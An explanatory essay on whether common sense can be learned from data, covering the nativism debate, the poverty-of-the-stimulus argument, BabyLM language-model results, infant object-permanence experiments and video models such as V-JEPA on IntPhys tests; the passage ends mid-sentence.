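# Can common sense and moral competence be learned from data alone?

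## The question and the arguments behind it

Common sense is the everyday understanding of the world that people use without being taught it and mostly without noticing. Some of it is physical, such as knowing that a glass will fall if it slides off a table. Some is social, such as knowing that a woman who left the kitchen before her husband moved the car keys will look for them where she last saw them. Some is moral, such as knowing that it is worse to knock a child over on purpose than by accident, even when the bruise is the same. Almost any adult would agree with all of this, and hardly anyone remembers learning it.

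Philosophers have argued since antiquity about where such understanding comes from. *Nativism* is the view that some knowledge, or some learning machinery specific to a domain, is present before the relevant experience. *Empiricism* is the view that general-purpose learning from experience accounts for a given ability. Plato and Descartes accepted nativism, while Aristotle, Locke and Hume opposed it. Cain explains in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that the modern dispute differs from theirs mainly in its evidence, as both sides now appeal to experiments. Nativists now attribute what is innate to evolution, whereas Plato attributed it to a previous life and Descartes to God.

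Empiricists and nativists now also argue about artificial neural networks. Unlike a child, a network starts from a state that its builders chose and learns from data that they can inspect and change. When a language model (a network that learns by predicting text) correctly answers a question about falling glasses, an empiricist can point to an ability that seems to have come from data. Whether it did, and what that would imply about children, depends on arguments that were developed in the study of grammar.

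### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky revived nativism in the twentieth century with the claim that a learner's input underdetermines what the learner comes to know, so that the learner must have supplied the rest. This is the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, sets it out in five premises, which in plain words run as follows:

1. Children acquire a certain piece of knowledge about their language.
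2. Their evidence for it consists of the sentences they hear, perhaps together with the situations in which they hear them.
3. They bring to this evidence some general-purpose learning abilities, such as statistical inference.
4. Those abilities, applied to that evidence, could not produce the knowledge in question.
5. Whatever makes up the shortfall is specific to language.

The first four premises imply that something innate contributes. The fifth is needed to conclude that it is a language faculty rather than, say, a good memory for patterns.

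The usual illustration is the English yes/no question. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" A child who heard only simple pairs like this could settle on either of two rules: move the first "is" to the front, or move the "is" of the main clause to the front. The two rules give the same result unless the subject contains its own "is". Given "The man who is tall is in the room", the main-clause rule gives "Is the man who is tall in the room?" and the first-"is" rule gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no English speaker accepts. Chomsky held that a person might go through much of life without meeting a sentence that decides between the rules, and that the wrong rule is the simpler one for a learner who merely counts words. Yet children get it right: *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic experiment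 by Crain and Nakayama, in which children from about four years and seven months consistently followed the structure of the sentence.

Critics have attacked every premise, but the argument depends most on the fourth, which is also the hardest to check. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, say the argument's weakness is that it is very hard to assess which conclusions the linguistic evidence warrants. Some researchers who searched collections of real speech concluded that children hear more of the decisive sentences than Chomsky supposed. Dupre stresses that the empiricist must show that every such piece of knowledge can be learned by every child who acquires it, including children who happened to hear little that was relevant. The evidence must also be something the child can attend to and process, not merely data present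 in the child's surroundings.

Outside grammar, the argument usually takes a simpler form. Cain writes that if an ability regularly appears before a child could plausibly have had the experiences needed to learn it, it must be innate. Psychologists apply this version to knowledge of objects and other minds, and some theorists have applied it to morality. Its strength depends on when the ability appears and how much a few months of experience could teach, both of which are hard to measure.

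### What might be innate

Nobody in this debate now defends the blank slate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, writes in *5 myths about learning and innateness* that "unless you believe in magic, you are already, like it or not, a nativist". He is right that any learner must begin with some way of learning, but if nativism meant only that, there would be nothing to dispute. Dupre therefore distinguishes systems dedicated to a single domain from flexible systems that serve many, and empiricists deny that the dedicated ones are innate.

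A separate distinction is between innate content and innate machinery. Innate content would be a particular concept or expectation, such as the expectation that things go on existing out of sight. Innate machinery would be a particular way of learning, such as a tendency to follow bounded, moving things with the eyes. A few weeks of looking in this way might produce the same expectation, so an early ability may reflect either content or machinery. The same ambiguity affects networks, because an architecture is machinery even if its designers wrote no content into it. Linguistics has moved towards machinery. Dupre reports that older accounts gave children innate propositions about which languages are possible, whereas most recent ones propose constraints on how a language system can develop, or biases towards some hypotheses over others.

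The best-known proposal about common sense is *core knowledge*, from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. She holds that infants have a handful of early, evolved systems, each confined to one subject. Cain lists six, which cover objects, number, places (the layout of the surrounding terrain), forms (the shapes and functions of plants and later of tools), agents (who act on their intentions) and social beings (who share experiences and form bonds). Children go beyond these systems by combining them, with much help from language. On Spelke's account, for example, an infant cannot yet connect the person who reaches for a cup with the person who shares a smile. Susan Carey, whose theory is close to Spelke's, counts three systems (objects, agents and number), adds an innate concept of cause, and attributes a great deal to later learning. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts,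 core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, think that six systems are too few and that poverty-of-the-stimulus considerations call for more innate structure.

Radical empiricists such as the philosopher Jesse Prinz reply that a theory with one source of knowledge is simpler than a theory with two. Cain is unpersuaded, arguing that a mind without specialised parts would itself need explaining, since the rest of the body consists of specialised, evolved parts and spiders do not learn to spin webs.

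The rational constructivists, led by Alison Gopnik, take a position between these camps. They accept that infants have innate starting theories but expect experience to replace them soon. In their account, the child behaves like a Bayesian scientist. She holds several hypotheses about what causes what, shifts her confidence as evidence comes in, and tests her ideas by intervening, as when she presses a button again to find out whether it really lights up the toy. This account weakens the poverty argument because evidence that is compatible with many hypotheses can still make one of them much more probable than the rest, which is enough for a learner who reasons with probabilities. Cain objects that the theory's supporters have not yet specified what the starting theories contain, or how children arrive at the hypotheses they test. Until they do, the starting theories could include much of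 the innate knowledge that nativists propose.

Infants cannot answer questions, so much of the evidence comes from where they look and for how long. In the *violation-of-expectation* method, an experimenter repeatedly shows an infant an ordinary event until the infant loses interest. The infant then sees two test events, one consistent with the expectation being studied and one that seems impossible because of a hidden trick. If infants on average look longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that they expected something else. A careful design makes the impossible event more similar to the one the infants are already bored with, so that novelty alone would make them look longer at the possible event. Cain's example, a block that seems to vanish behind a rotating screen, has this feature. The method still measures only looking, so it takes further inference to conclude that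 a longer look reflects surprise and that the surprise reflects a concept. The result also doesn't show whether the infant learned the expectation in the months before the test.

### Two questions and a very large gap

People often confuse the question of how children acquire an ability with the question of whether any learner could acquire it from data. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two corresponding claims in linguistics. The strong claim is that no statistical learner without built-in grammar could master the rules of a language, and the weaker claim is that children could not do so from the kind and quantity of speech they hear. Large language models seriously challenge the strong claim, since they write grammatical prose and nobody programmed a grammar into them, but they challenge the weaker claim much less.

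The reason is that large models train on far more text than children hear. Dupre's companion piece in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, gives an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year for what children hear, or 20 to 70 million by the age of ten. Recent large models train on tens of trillions of *tokens*, the chunks into which software cuts text. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is modest by that standard, is about 210,000 to 750,000 times larger than what the ten-year-old has heard. A child would need about two to seven and a half million years to hear that much. A long word may take several tokens, but correcting for this would not come close to closing the gap.

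*What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) explains when a model's success counts as evidence about children. A model can provide a *possibility proof*, which shows that some learner can acquire an ability from given data, but not that humans acquire it that way. To get one, the experimenter runs an *ablation* experiment. She picks a target ability and an advantage that people suppose is necessary for it, either an innate bias or a kind of input, then trains a model without that advantage and tests for the ability. In the paper's toy example, she deletes from the corpus every sentence as deeply nested as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", and then checks whether the model still prefers "lives" to "live" in that position. If it does, direct exposure to such sentences is unnecessary for that model.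 The result extends to children only if the model has no other substantial advantage over them that could have made up for the loss.

No one could run such an experiment on a child. The closest alternative with human subjects is to teach people an invented language. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) points out that these languages often have fewer than 50 words, so it is unclear whether people learn them the way they learned their first language.

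Warstadt and Bowman also explain why success is more informative than failure. If a model succeeds with less to go on than a child has, then a child with the same starting biases and richer input should succeed too. If the model fails, the cause may be any of the things it lacked. Children see and touch what people talk about, take part in conversations, and hear the rhythm and melody of speech. Models have advantages too, including more text, much of it edited, along with punctuation and a larger working memory. Experimenters can easily take text away from a model, but giving it a child's experience is very hard, so they can approach the conditions for an informative success far more easily than those for an informative failure.

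A machine that learns grammar from trillions of words does not refute nativism about humans, because nativists claim that the tens of millions of words a child hears are too few. Even if a machine learned grammar from as many words as a child hears, that would show only that innate grammar is unnecessary. Humans might still have it, as Warstadt and Bowman note, because a creature that starts with crucial knowledge has an advantage over one that must acquire it.

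A machine's failure does not establish nativism either. For example, people who start a language late in life learn it less well, a pattern known as a critical period effect. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports that language models remain much more adaptable late in training than people do. That is strong evidence that experience alone need not produce the human pattern, but the paper concludes that it is only weak evidence for an innate mechanism in humans, because models and people differ in so many other ways.

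### What small models have learned

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, puts these ideas into practice. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or at most 100 million words, and the organisers test its grammar and other abilities. Since the third edition, the rules have also limited training to the equivalent of about ten passes through the corpus (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The fourth edition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

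The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model's score is the fraction of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores about 0.5. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best small model trained on a child-sized corpus scores 0.81 after 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Individual people score about 0.9, and their pooled answers reach 0.96.

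Models do worse on the constructions that nativists argue about. Yang and colleagues built a test from these constructions, and a model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on it. On yes/no questions the model did hardly better than chance, and a larger corpus did not help. Other researchers have improved results by changing the training objective or adding information about meaning, but Yang and colleagues note that most of the positive results come from artificial data.

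Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor prove that grammar is innate, and this seems the right reading. They add an observation that ought to worry anyone who treats these models as stand-ins for children. It made no consistent difference whether a model trained on speech to children or on Wikipedia. If networks learned as children do, one would expect the child's kind of input to matter. (The inference is not airtight, because a test made of tidy written sentences might not reward whatever it is that parental talk teaches.)

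Bowers (2025), in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, goes further and argues that networks lack biases that children have. He says that, unlike networks, children who hear only a degraded language create a well-structured one, and that only humans show a critical period. He also says that networks learn humanly impossible languages about as easily as possible ones. This last claim is disputed. Dupre's supplement describes experiments by Kallini and colleagues in which models did favour human-like languages over ones that, for example, reverse the string of words. Even if networks have such a preference, empiricists must still show that it comes from general constraints on finding patterns and not from a language-specific bias unintentionally introduced by the architecture.

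The challenge's one result about common sense itself comes from EWoK, a test of world knowledge in which models also choose between two options. In the third edition, scores rose slightly with training but stayed between roughly 0.47 and 0.58, barely distinguishable from guessing, while the same models' grammar scores climbed. Training on a hundred million words seems to teach a network much about grammar but very little about the world.

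### Whether to build structure into machines

Engineers have their own version of the dispute, about what works. Luo, Li and Deng (2025) make the nativist case in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*. They borrow the phrase "start-up software" from Brenden Lake and colleagues to describe the core knowledge with which children begin. They argue that people develop complex skills from simple ones, while language models acquired the complex skills without the simple ones, which is why their performance can collapse when someone changes a detail of the task. Their evidence includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which came close to human performance at reading intentions but failed badly at working out how a scene looks from another person's position, something children can do at about three. Larger models did no better on that task. They also object, citing Marcus,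 that "it worked before" is a poor argument for making models bigger when nobody knows why it worked.

Evidence from 2024 models goes out of date quickly. The remedy that Luo and colleagues propose is also odd for a nativist position. They do not blame the architecture, and they suggest supplying core knowledge through a very large set of synthetic training examples, which is more data.

In *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, Long (2024) defends the empiricist side. He calls a system nativist if it starts with features specific to some domain, and empiricist if it starts only with general ones. He asks separately whether building in domain-specific structure is the only way to reach human-level AI and whether it is the most practical way.

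He argues that machines do not have to be given innate structure, because the arguments that they do rely on the poverty of the stimulus, the claim that children learn from too little data to explain what they come to know. Machines often have far more data than children. He also points out that natural selection produced whatever innate structure animals have without a designer who already understood objects or minds, so a sufficiently long general search can discover such structure. A nativist may answer that evolution had an enormous amount of time, but a search that takes very long is still possible.

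On the practical question, Long sees a trade-off between building machinery in directly and letting a system learn or evolve it, and he thinks the past decade has favoured learning. He relies on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton recalls how researchers in one field after another, including chess, tried to put their own knowledge into programs and lost to general methods that made better use of computation. In a passage quoted by Luo and colleagues, Sutton includes space, objects and multiple agents among the things that designers should not build in. Spelke lists places, objects and agents among the things that evolution did build in. Both can be right, because a child has only a few years and a few tens of millions of words to learn from, while an AI company can train a system without those limits.

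### What the data already contain

In replying, Long assumes that a machine gets the same kind of data as a child, only more of it. That is doubtful for text because of how a language model learns.

In *pretraining*, the model goes through a very large collection of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. Some models fill in gaps instead, and others predict images or video. *Post-training* comes later and shapes how the model responds. The model may imitate example answers, generate answers for human raters to compare, or receive an automatic reward when a program verifies that an answer is correct.

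The people who wrote the text already had common sense. They described dropped glasses accurately because they understood falling, and they wrote characters who act on their beliefs because they understood belief. A model that learns to continue such sentences may inherit knowledge that the writers did not themselves learn from text and perhaps, if the nativists are right, did not learn at all. Its success would then prove that common sense can be recovered from the writings of people who have it, but not that it can be acquired from the world.

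How much this matters varies with the domain. A child learning grammar, like the model, learns from people who already know the language, whereas an infant learning about solid objects learns from the objects themselves. The model probably inherits the most in moral judgment, because so much of what people write is praise, blame and excuses. But writers leave out what every reader knows, so the most basic facts about the physical world may be among the least recorded.

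"Learning from data alone" can mean learning from text, or from text together with images or video, which record some of the world directly, although someone still chose where to point the camera. In a more generous sense, the data can also include human feedback, meaning people's verdicts on the learner's own behaviour. A rater who marks an answer as callous has supplied a moral judgment, so a model that later avoids callous answers has learned from data alone only in this generous sense.

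BabyLM has a track for each of the three, except that another language model gives the feedback instead of a human. The student model in the feedback track may receive no more than 100 million words, but that count can be misleading because its teacher can be one of Meta's Llama models, which are trained on far more text. Even so, the feedback models did not generally outscore the text-only ones. Pictures have also helped little so far. The picture track drew only one entry in 2025, and it scored below the organisers' baselines.

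### Telling competence from performance

*Competence* is what a learner knows, and *performance* is what it does on a given occasion. Competence and good performance can each occur without the other. A toddler may understand a situation but fail a test because it overloads her memory or she misunderstands the question. A model may give the right answer because the question was in its training data. Dupre's supplement maintains that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments concern what people know, so a machine that merely produces the same sentences does not refute them. Researchers can look for the relevant knowledge inside a network by training a second program to detect a grammatical feature in the network's internal activity, then altering that activity to see whether behaviour changes. But most tests of common sense, for both infants and machines, are behavioural. *Moral competence* is a still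 higher standard. It means judging and acting well for relevant reasons across new situations, so memorising the approved answers is not enough.

Good behavioural tests prevent learners from using shortcuts to reach the correct answer. A *minimal pair* is two items that differ only in the feature under test, such as a sentence in which the girls insulted "themselves" and the same sentence with "herself", so sentence length and unusual words cannot explain the choice. Reworded items present the same problem in different language or with different surface details, and a learner that understood the original should also answer them correctly.

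A human baseline avoids the assumption that people would score perfectly, but it has to be interpreted carefully. The human figures for BLiMP come from 20 paid judges who saw 335 pairs each, while every model was tested on all 67,000. Bazin and colleagues also mention the complaint that people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it, which the models never have to do.

Transfer is the most demanding test because it measures what the learner does where its training gave no guidance. Warstadt and Bowman describe one such test, in grammar. A model learns to sort sentences into two groups. In every training sentence of one group, the main verb ends in "-ing" and "the" comes before "a", so the model could be using either cue. The model must then classify "A rumor that the CEO lost is spreading", where the cues conflict. The great majority of entries in the first BabyLM challenge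 followed the order of "the" and "a", but the winner of the 100-million-word track leaned slightly towards the verb.

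## Object permanence in infants and in video models

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants lack it until about nine months. If someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, a younger infant does not try to lift the cloth, although she can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget took this to mean that the toy no longer exists for her. But his own observations suggest another explanation. Retrieving the toy takes two different actions in the right order, and he had noticed that infants begin to combine actions this way only at about nine months. The younger infant may know where the toy is but be unable to organise a search, in which case her failure is one of performance rather than competence.

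### The rotating screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that only requires the infant to look. They tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and twelve days. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a dark stage, where a wooden screen lay flat on the floor. The screen rose like a drawbridge, swung 180 degrees away from the infant until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back, all in about 12 seconds. The experimenters repeated this until the infant lost interest, which they defined as looking half as long over three consecutive trials as over the first three. This took about seven trials on average.

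The experimenters then placed a bright yellow box behind the screen, in its path, and made sure that the infant saw it. After that they alternated two events, usually showing each one three times:

- In the possible event, the screen rises, hides the box, stops on reaching it at 120 degrees, and swings back.
- In the impossible event, the screen rises, hides the box and keeps going through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone. When it swings back, the box is standing where it was.

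The trick relied on a one-way mirror. The experimenters could switch the lights to replace the infant's view of the stage with one of an identical stage that had no box in the way. They had also switched the lights during habituation, so the infants had already seen the slight flicker.

The infants had already grown bored with the full swing, so novelty alone should make them look longer at the possible event. An infant has a reason to look longer at the impossible event only if she takes account of a box she can't see.

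The infants looked longer at the impossible event in all three rounds, whichever event came first (p = 0.0004). To test whether they simply liked big swings, the experimenters ran a control with 22 other infants, placing the box to one side where the screen could not hit it. These infants showed no overall preference (p = 0.42), although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first round.

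Baillargeon and her co-authors concluded that five-month-olds understand both that the box still exists in the same place after the screen has covered it and that one solid thing cannot pass through another. The infants needed both pieces of knowledge to find the impossible event odd. They also had to remember the box for at least three seconds, the time the screen took to reach it. The paper did not settle how infants acquire this knowledge, and five-month-olds have already been awake for well over a thousand hours.

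### Novelty or impossibility

Critics accepted that the infants looked longer but disputed why. Marshall Haith, a developmental psychologist, had earlier suggested that artefacts or short-lived afterimages might explain some of these results. In 1997 he debated Spelke at a meeting of the Society for Research in Child Development. In *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, Haith (1998) complained that psychologists were giving infant behaviour an interpretation "that is much too rich". Spelke (1998) replied that the field at last had tools for studying the minds of children who cannot yet speak.

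*Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) is the most detailed challenge. Infants usually prefer what is new, but they may keep watching something familiar if they have not finished taking it in. If many of the 1985 infants were still taking in the full swing, they would have looked longer at the impossible event because it repeated that swing, even if they knew nothing about boxes.

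To separate the explanations, the experimenters habituated different infants to different events, including the impossible one, and then tested all of them on everything. They modelled looking time as

L ± S ± B ± P

where L is the general level of looking. The model adds S if the screen's swing differs from the one the infant is used to, and subtracts S if it is the same. It treats B in the same way for the presence or absence of the box. It adds P if the event is impossible and subtracts P if it is possible. Infants who respond only to impossibility would have a positive P, with S and B at zero. Infants who respond only to what is new or familiar would have P at zero. S and B can be negative, which means a preference for the familiar.

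These are the average looking times in seconds, with 12 infants in each row:

| Habituated to | Full swing, no box | Short swing, stops at box | Full swing "through" box | Short swing, no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full swing, no box | 11.0 | 18.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Short swing, stops at box | 20.4 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
| Full swing "through" box | 13.3 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 20.1 |

In every row, infants looked for the shortest time at the event they already knew and for the longest time at the event in which both the swing and the box had changed. Adding P to the model explained nothing further (p = 0.92). Infants habituated to the impossible event lost interest about as quickly as infants habituated to the other events, which would be unexpected if the impossible event had surprised them. The first row contains the 1985 comparison. Infants there looked longer at the possible event (18.7 seconds)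 than at the impossible one (13.9 seconds), the reverse of the 1985 result, though the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, infants who had seen the swing only three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than infants who had seen it seven times.

Nativists have a good reply in the original control experiment. Those infants had grown used to the same full swing and then saw the same two swings. If familiarity produced the 1985 result, they should also have preferred the full swing, but overall they did not. Bogartz and his co-authors can answer that preferences vary between infants, so two small groups may differ by chance. But their own comparison rests on 12 infants who saw each event once.

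Individual small experiments cannot settle this question, but a pooled analysis is more informative. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 published and unpublished studies under a plan registered in advance. They found that an event's visual novelty and the degree to which it violates expectations independently affect infants' looking. Johns Hopkins University (2024), where one of the researchers works, presented this as a validation of the method. The finding does support the method, but doesn't show which influence was at work in the rotating-screen study. Other measures of surprise have so far added little. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured the pupils of 21 infants aged nine to ten months as they watched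 four kinds of violation, including violations of solidity, and found no clear general response.

The evidence that infants in their first year have expectations about hidden objects is therefore better than the evidence from the rotating screen alone. Researchers have used machines to test the separate question of whether such expectations can be learned just by watching.

### Surprise as prediction error

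Researchers can't use looking time to measure surprise in a network, so they have it predict the next part of a video and measure how wrong the prediction is.

The best-known example is V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. Its *encoder* turns a stretch of video into a *representation*, a long list of numbers. Its *predictor* takes the representation of a video with some regions blanked out and estimates the representation of the missing regions. V-JEPA never has to fill in the missing pixels, so it doesn't need to predict details that hardly matter. In a street scene, for example, it can learn about the cars without accounting for every leaf on the trees (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

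Training adjusts both parts to make the following error small:

E = ‖ p(f(x)) − f′(y) ‖

Here x is the visible part of the video, y is the missing part, f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and f′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The bars mean taking the difference between each predicted number and the actual one, ignoring the sign, and adding up or averaging the differences. The training uses no human labels and no examples of impossible events.

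To test the model, researchers let x be the frames so far and y the frames that come next. E then measures how badly the prediction missed, and this is the model's "surprise". For two clips that match except that one contains an impossible event, Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score as

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

The model passes the pair if S is greater than zero, so guessing would pass half the pairs.

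Suppose a representation has only four numbers. A ball has rolled behind a wall, and the model predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) for the moment when it should come out. In the possible clip, the ball emerges and the actual representation is (0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4). The differences are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.05. In the impossible clip, the ball has vanished and the actual representation is (0.3, 0.1, 0.8, 0.4). The second difference is now 0.4, and the average is 0.15. S is therefore 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so the model passes.

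### Success on IntPhys

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues applied this method to V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). The model passed 98% of the pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. On a separate set of IntPhys videos, it did at least as well as people recruited online. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other tests. A model that predicts pixels and two general models from 2024 that process both text and video scored little better than untrained networks.

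V-JEPA also needed surprisingly little video. Its largest source was about 15 years of instructional clips, such as cooking lessons. A model retrained on only 128 hours of these clips, roughly a tenth of the time a five-month-old has spent awake, still passed more than 70% of the pairs for every IntPhys property the researchers considered. The comparison with an infant understates the model's exposure, though, because training ran through the equivalent of 30 years of video, repeating each of the 128 hours about 2,000 times. The kind of video also mattered, since a model trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance.

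Garrido and his co-authors conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. Their result is some evidence that such understanding is possible without it, because V-JEPA's designers did not build in the concept of an object. They did build in machinery, however, by having the model predict representations instead of pixels, and they say that choice was key. The result therefore counts against the need for innate content, but not against the need for innate machinery.

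V-JEPA did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but it did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity and collisions. The rotating-screen event is impossible only because solid objects cannot pass through each other, so these results give little reason to think V-JEPA would react to it as the infants did.

A version of the novelty objection applies to video models too. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod point out in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* that a violation such as an object "teleporting" across the scene also breaks the low-level statistical patterns of natural video. A model could register the sudden jump without knowing anything about objects.

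### What changed in IntPhys 2

With IntPhys nearly solved, some of the same researchers built a harder version. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,416 videos made with a video game engine. The new test keeps the original's scoring method and its useful design, in which each scene consists of four clips, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path and carries straight on, which is possible if the path is clear but not if a brick stands in the way. A model that merely rates one kind of movement as more surprising will get one pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50%.

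They changed the following:

- The scenes look realistic, with shadows, textures and varied backgrounds.
- In many clips the camera moves, so an object may go out of view because the camera has turned away.
- Every violation involves something that goes out of sight, and it stays there longer than in earlier tests.
- Each physical principle appears in several kinds of scene instead of one.

The scores fell sharply. The two IntPhys 2 columns in the table show scores on the main set and on a held-out set whose answers the researchers did not publish.

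| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (multimodal) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |

The models' figures for the main set are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so they are, if anything, too high. People had the harder task, because they judged each clip by itself instead of comparing two. The multimodal models are from 2024 and 2025, and Google and others have released several generations since, so that row shows results as of mid-2025 and is weak evidence of what such models can do now.

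V-JEPA scored only 52% on the easiest scenes, which have simple surroundings and colourful shapes, so realistic scenery doesn't explain its poor performance. The models also stayed close to chance when the camera was still, so camera movement isn't the main cause either. Bordes and colleagues identify memory as a notable factor. V-JEPA typically processes three or four seconds of video at a time, but these clips last about ten, so the model may have no record of a hidden object by the time it should reappear. This limit could explain the low scores without a poor grasp of physics, but the model would still lack a large part of object permanence, which is remembering what has gone out of sight.

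### Tracking a hidden object

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2 for object permanence. They made pairs of simple animated scenes in which a ball moves along a row and then a region of the picture goes blank. In one version the ball is still moving inside that region, and in the other it has ceased to exist. Everything outside the region is identical. They then checked which version the model's prediction for the blank region resembled more.

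With the middle-sized of three versions of the model, the prediction favoured the ball's presence in 92% of scenes at the moment the region went blank. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. The largest version did hardly better. Results were somewhat better when the ball had stopped moving before it disappeared, but the middle-sized model's predictions still favoured its presence in only 41% of scenes on average. For comparison, the box in the 1985 experiment was also stationary, and the infants had to keep it in mind for three seconds. When the researchers also blanked out 90% of the rest of the picture, as happens in training, the middle-sized model's predictions favoured the moving ball's presence for 1.1 seconds, but those of the other two versions did not.

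The encoder retained the information. After a ball went into a box and the lid closed, a simple classifier reading the encoder's output could tell with 91 to 100% accuracy, for the full 3.5 seconds of the test, whether the box contained a ball. The predictor made almost no use of this information, which is a rather literal case of competence without performance. Half a second after the box closed, the same kind of classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

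Xie and Alanwar also found that after only 3,000 training steps on animated scenes of balls entering boxes, the predictor represented the ball as present when the box opened in every test scene, up from 5%. Further training on ordinary video of people and robots handling things, without any animated scenes, kept a moving ball in the predictions for more than a second. A limited form of object permanence can therefore be learned from video, but the original training had not required it.

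The lessons with boxes raised the middle-sized model's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. But so did lessons without boxes, which did not teach the model that a ball put in a box stays there. So a high IntPhys score is poor evidence that a model represents hidden objects as still present.

### What the error responds to

If the score does not reliably reflect permanence, it may reflect something else about the videos. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this on V-JEPA 2 in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. In their videos, a ball drops towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. The ball cannot physically fall through the platform or stop in mid-air over the gap. If the model's error measures physical surprise, it should therefore be higher for falling when the platform is present and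 higher for stopping when it is missing.

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the gap and on the platform. Over the gap, this looked like an understanding of gravity, and a researcher who had tested only that setting would have reported a success. On the platform, however, the model seemed to predict that balls would pass through solid surfaces. When Hristov and his co-authors set one threshold for calling a clip impossible, the model classified 81% of clips correctly over the gap and 27% on the platform.

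They also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of IntPhys 2 videos. The classifiers identified which of four versions of a clip's colouring and brightness they were given about 98% of the time. They distinguished possible from impossible events about 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Because the two tasks differ in difficulty, the gap between these scores doesn't measure how much more information the representations contain about colour than about physics. But the second score shows that the physical information is hard for a simple classifier to detect.

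In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of intuitive physics by using a more powerful classifier, which follows how the representation changes over time. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance about one time in six. V-JEPA 2 reached 66%. VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels, reached 74%, so predicting representations may matter less than Garrido and colleagues supposed. Such results require caution, because a powerful classifier trained on labelled examples can do some of the learning itself.

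The result can also depend on where in the picture the error is measured. Xu and Cai compared the error over the whole picture with the error in just the area where the violation happens. In one pair the local score was +0.069, a clear pass, while the score for the whole picture was −0.017, a fail. In another, the model passed on the whole picture but failed in the area of the violation. The two methods disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs early in the training of a model that learned from infants' head-camera video, when it passed fewer than half the pairs by either method. By the end of training they disagreed on about 11%. The disagreement may be worst in models that have learned little, but a model can still pass for the wrong reason when it is judged by a single score for a whole video.

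The developmental psychologists had a comparable problem and dealt with it by adding control conditions. The ball and the gap are the same sort of control, and a model's surprise score on a physics test is much more informative when reported with such a control.

### The flip test

Another approach is to test a model on what it predicts instead of using a surprise score. Video generators make this easy because they continue a video from its first frame. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, gave 11 of them pairs of nearly identical first frames with opposite futures. For example, a box might rest on the edge of a table, a few millimetres short of the tipping point in one frame and a few millimetres past it in the other. A model gets credit only if both of its videos show the right outcome. Random guessing would score 25%, and predicting the same outcome every time would score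 zero.

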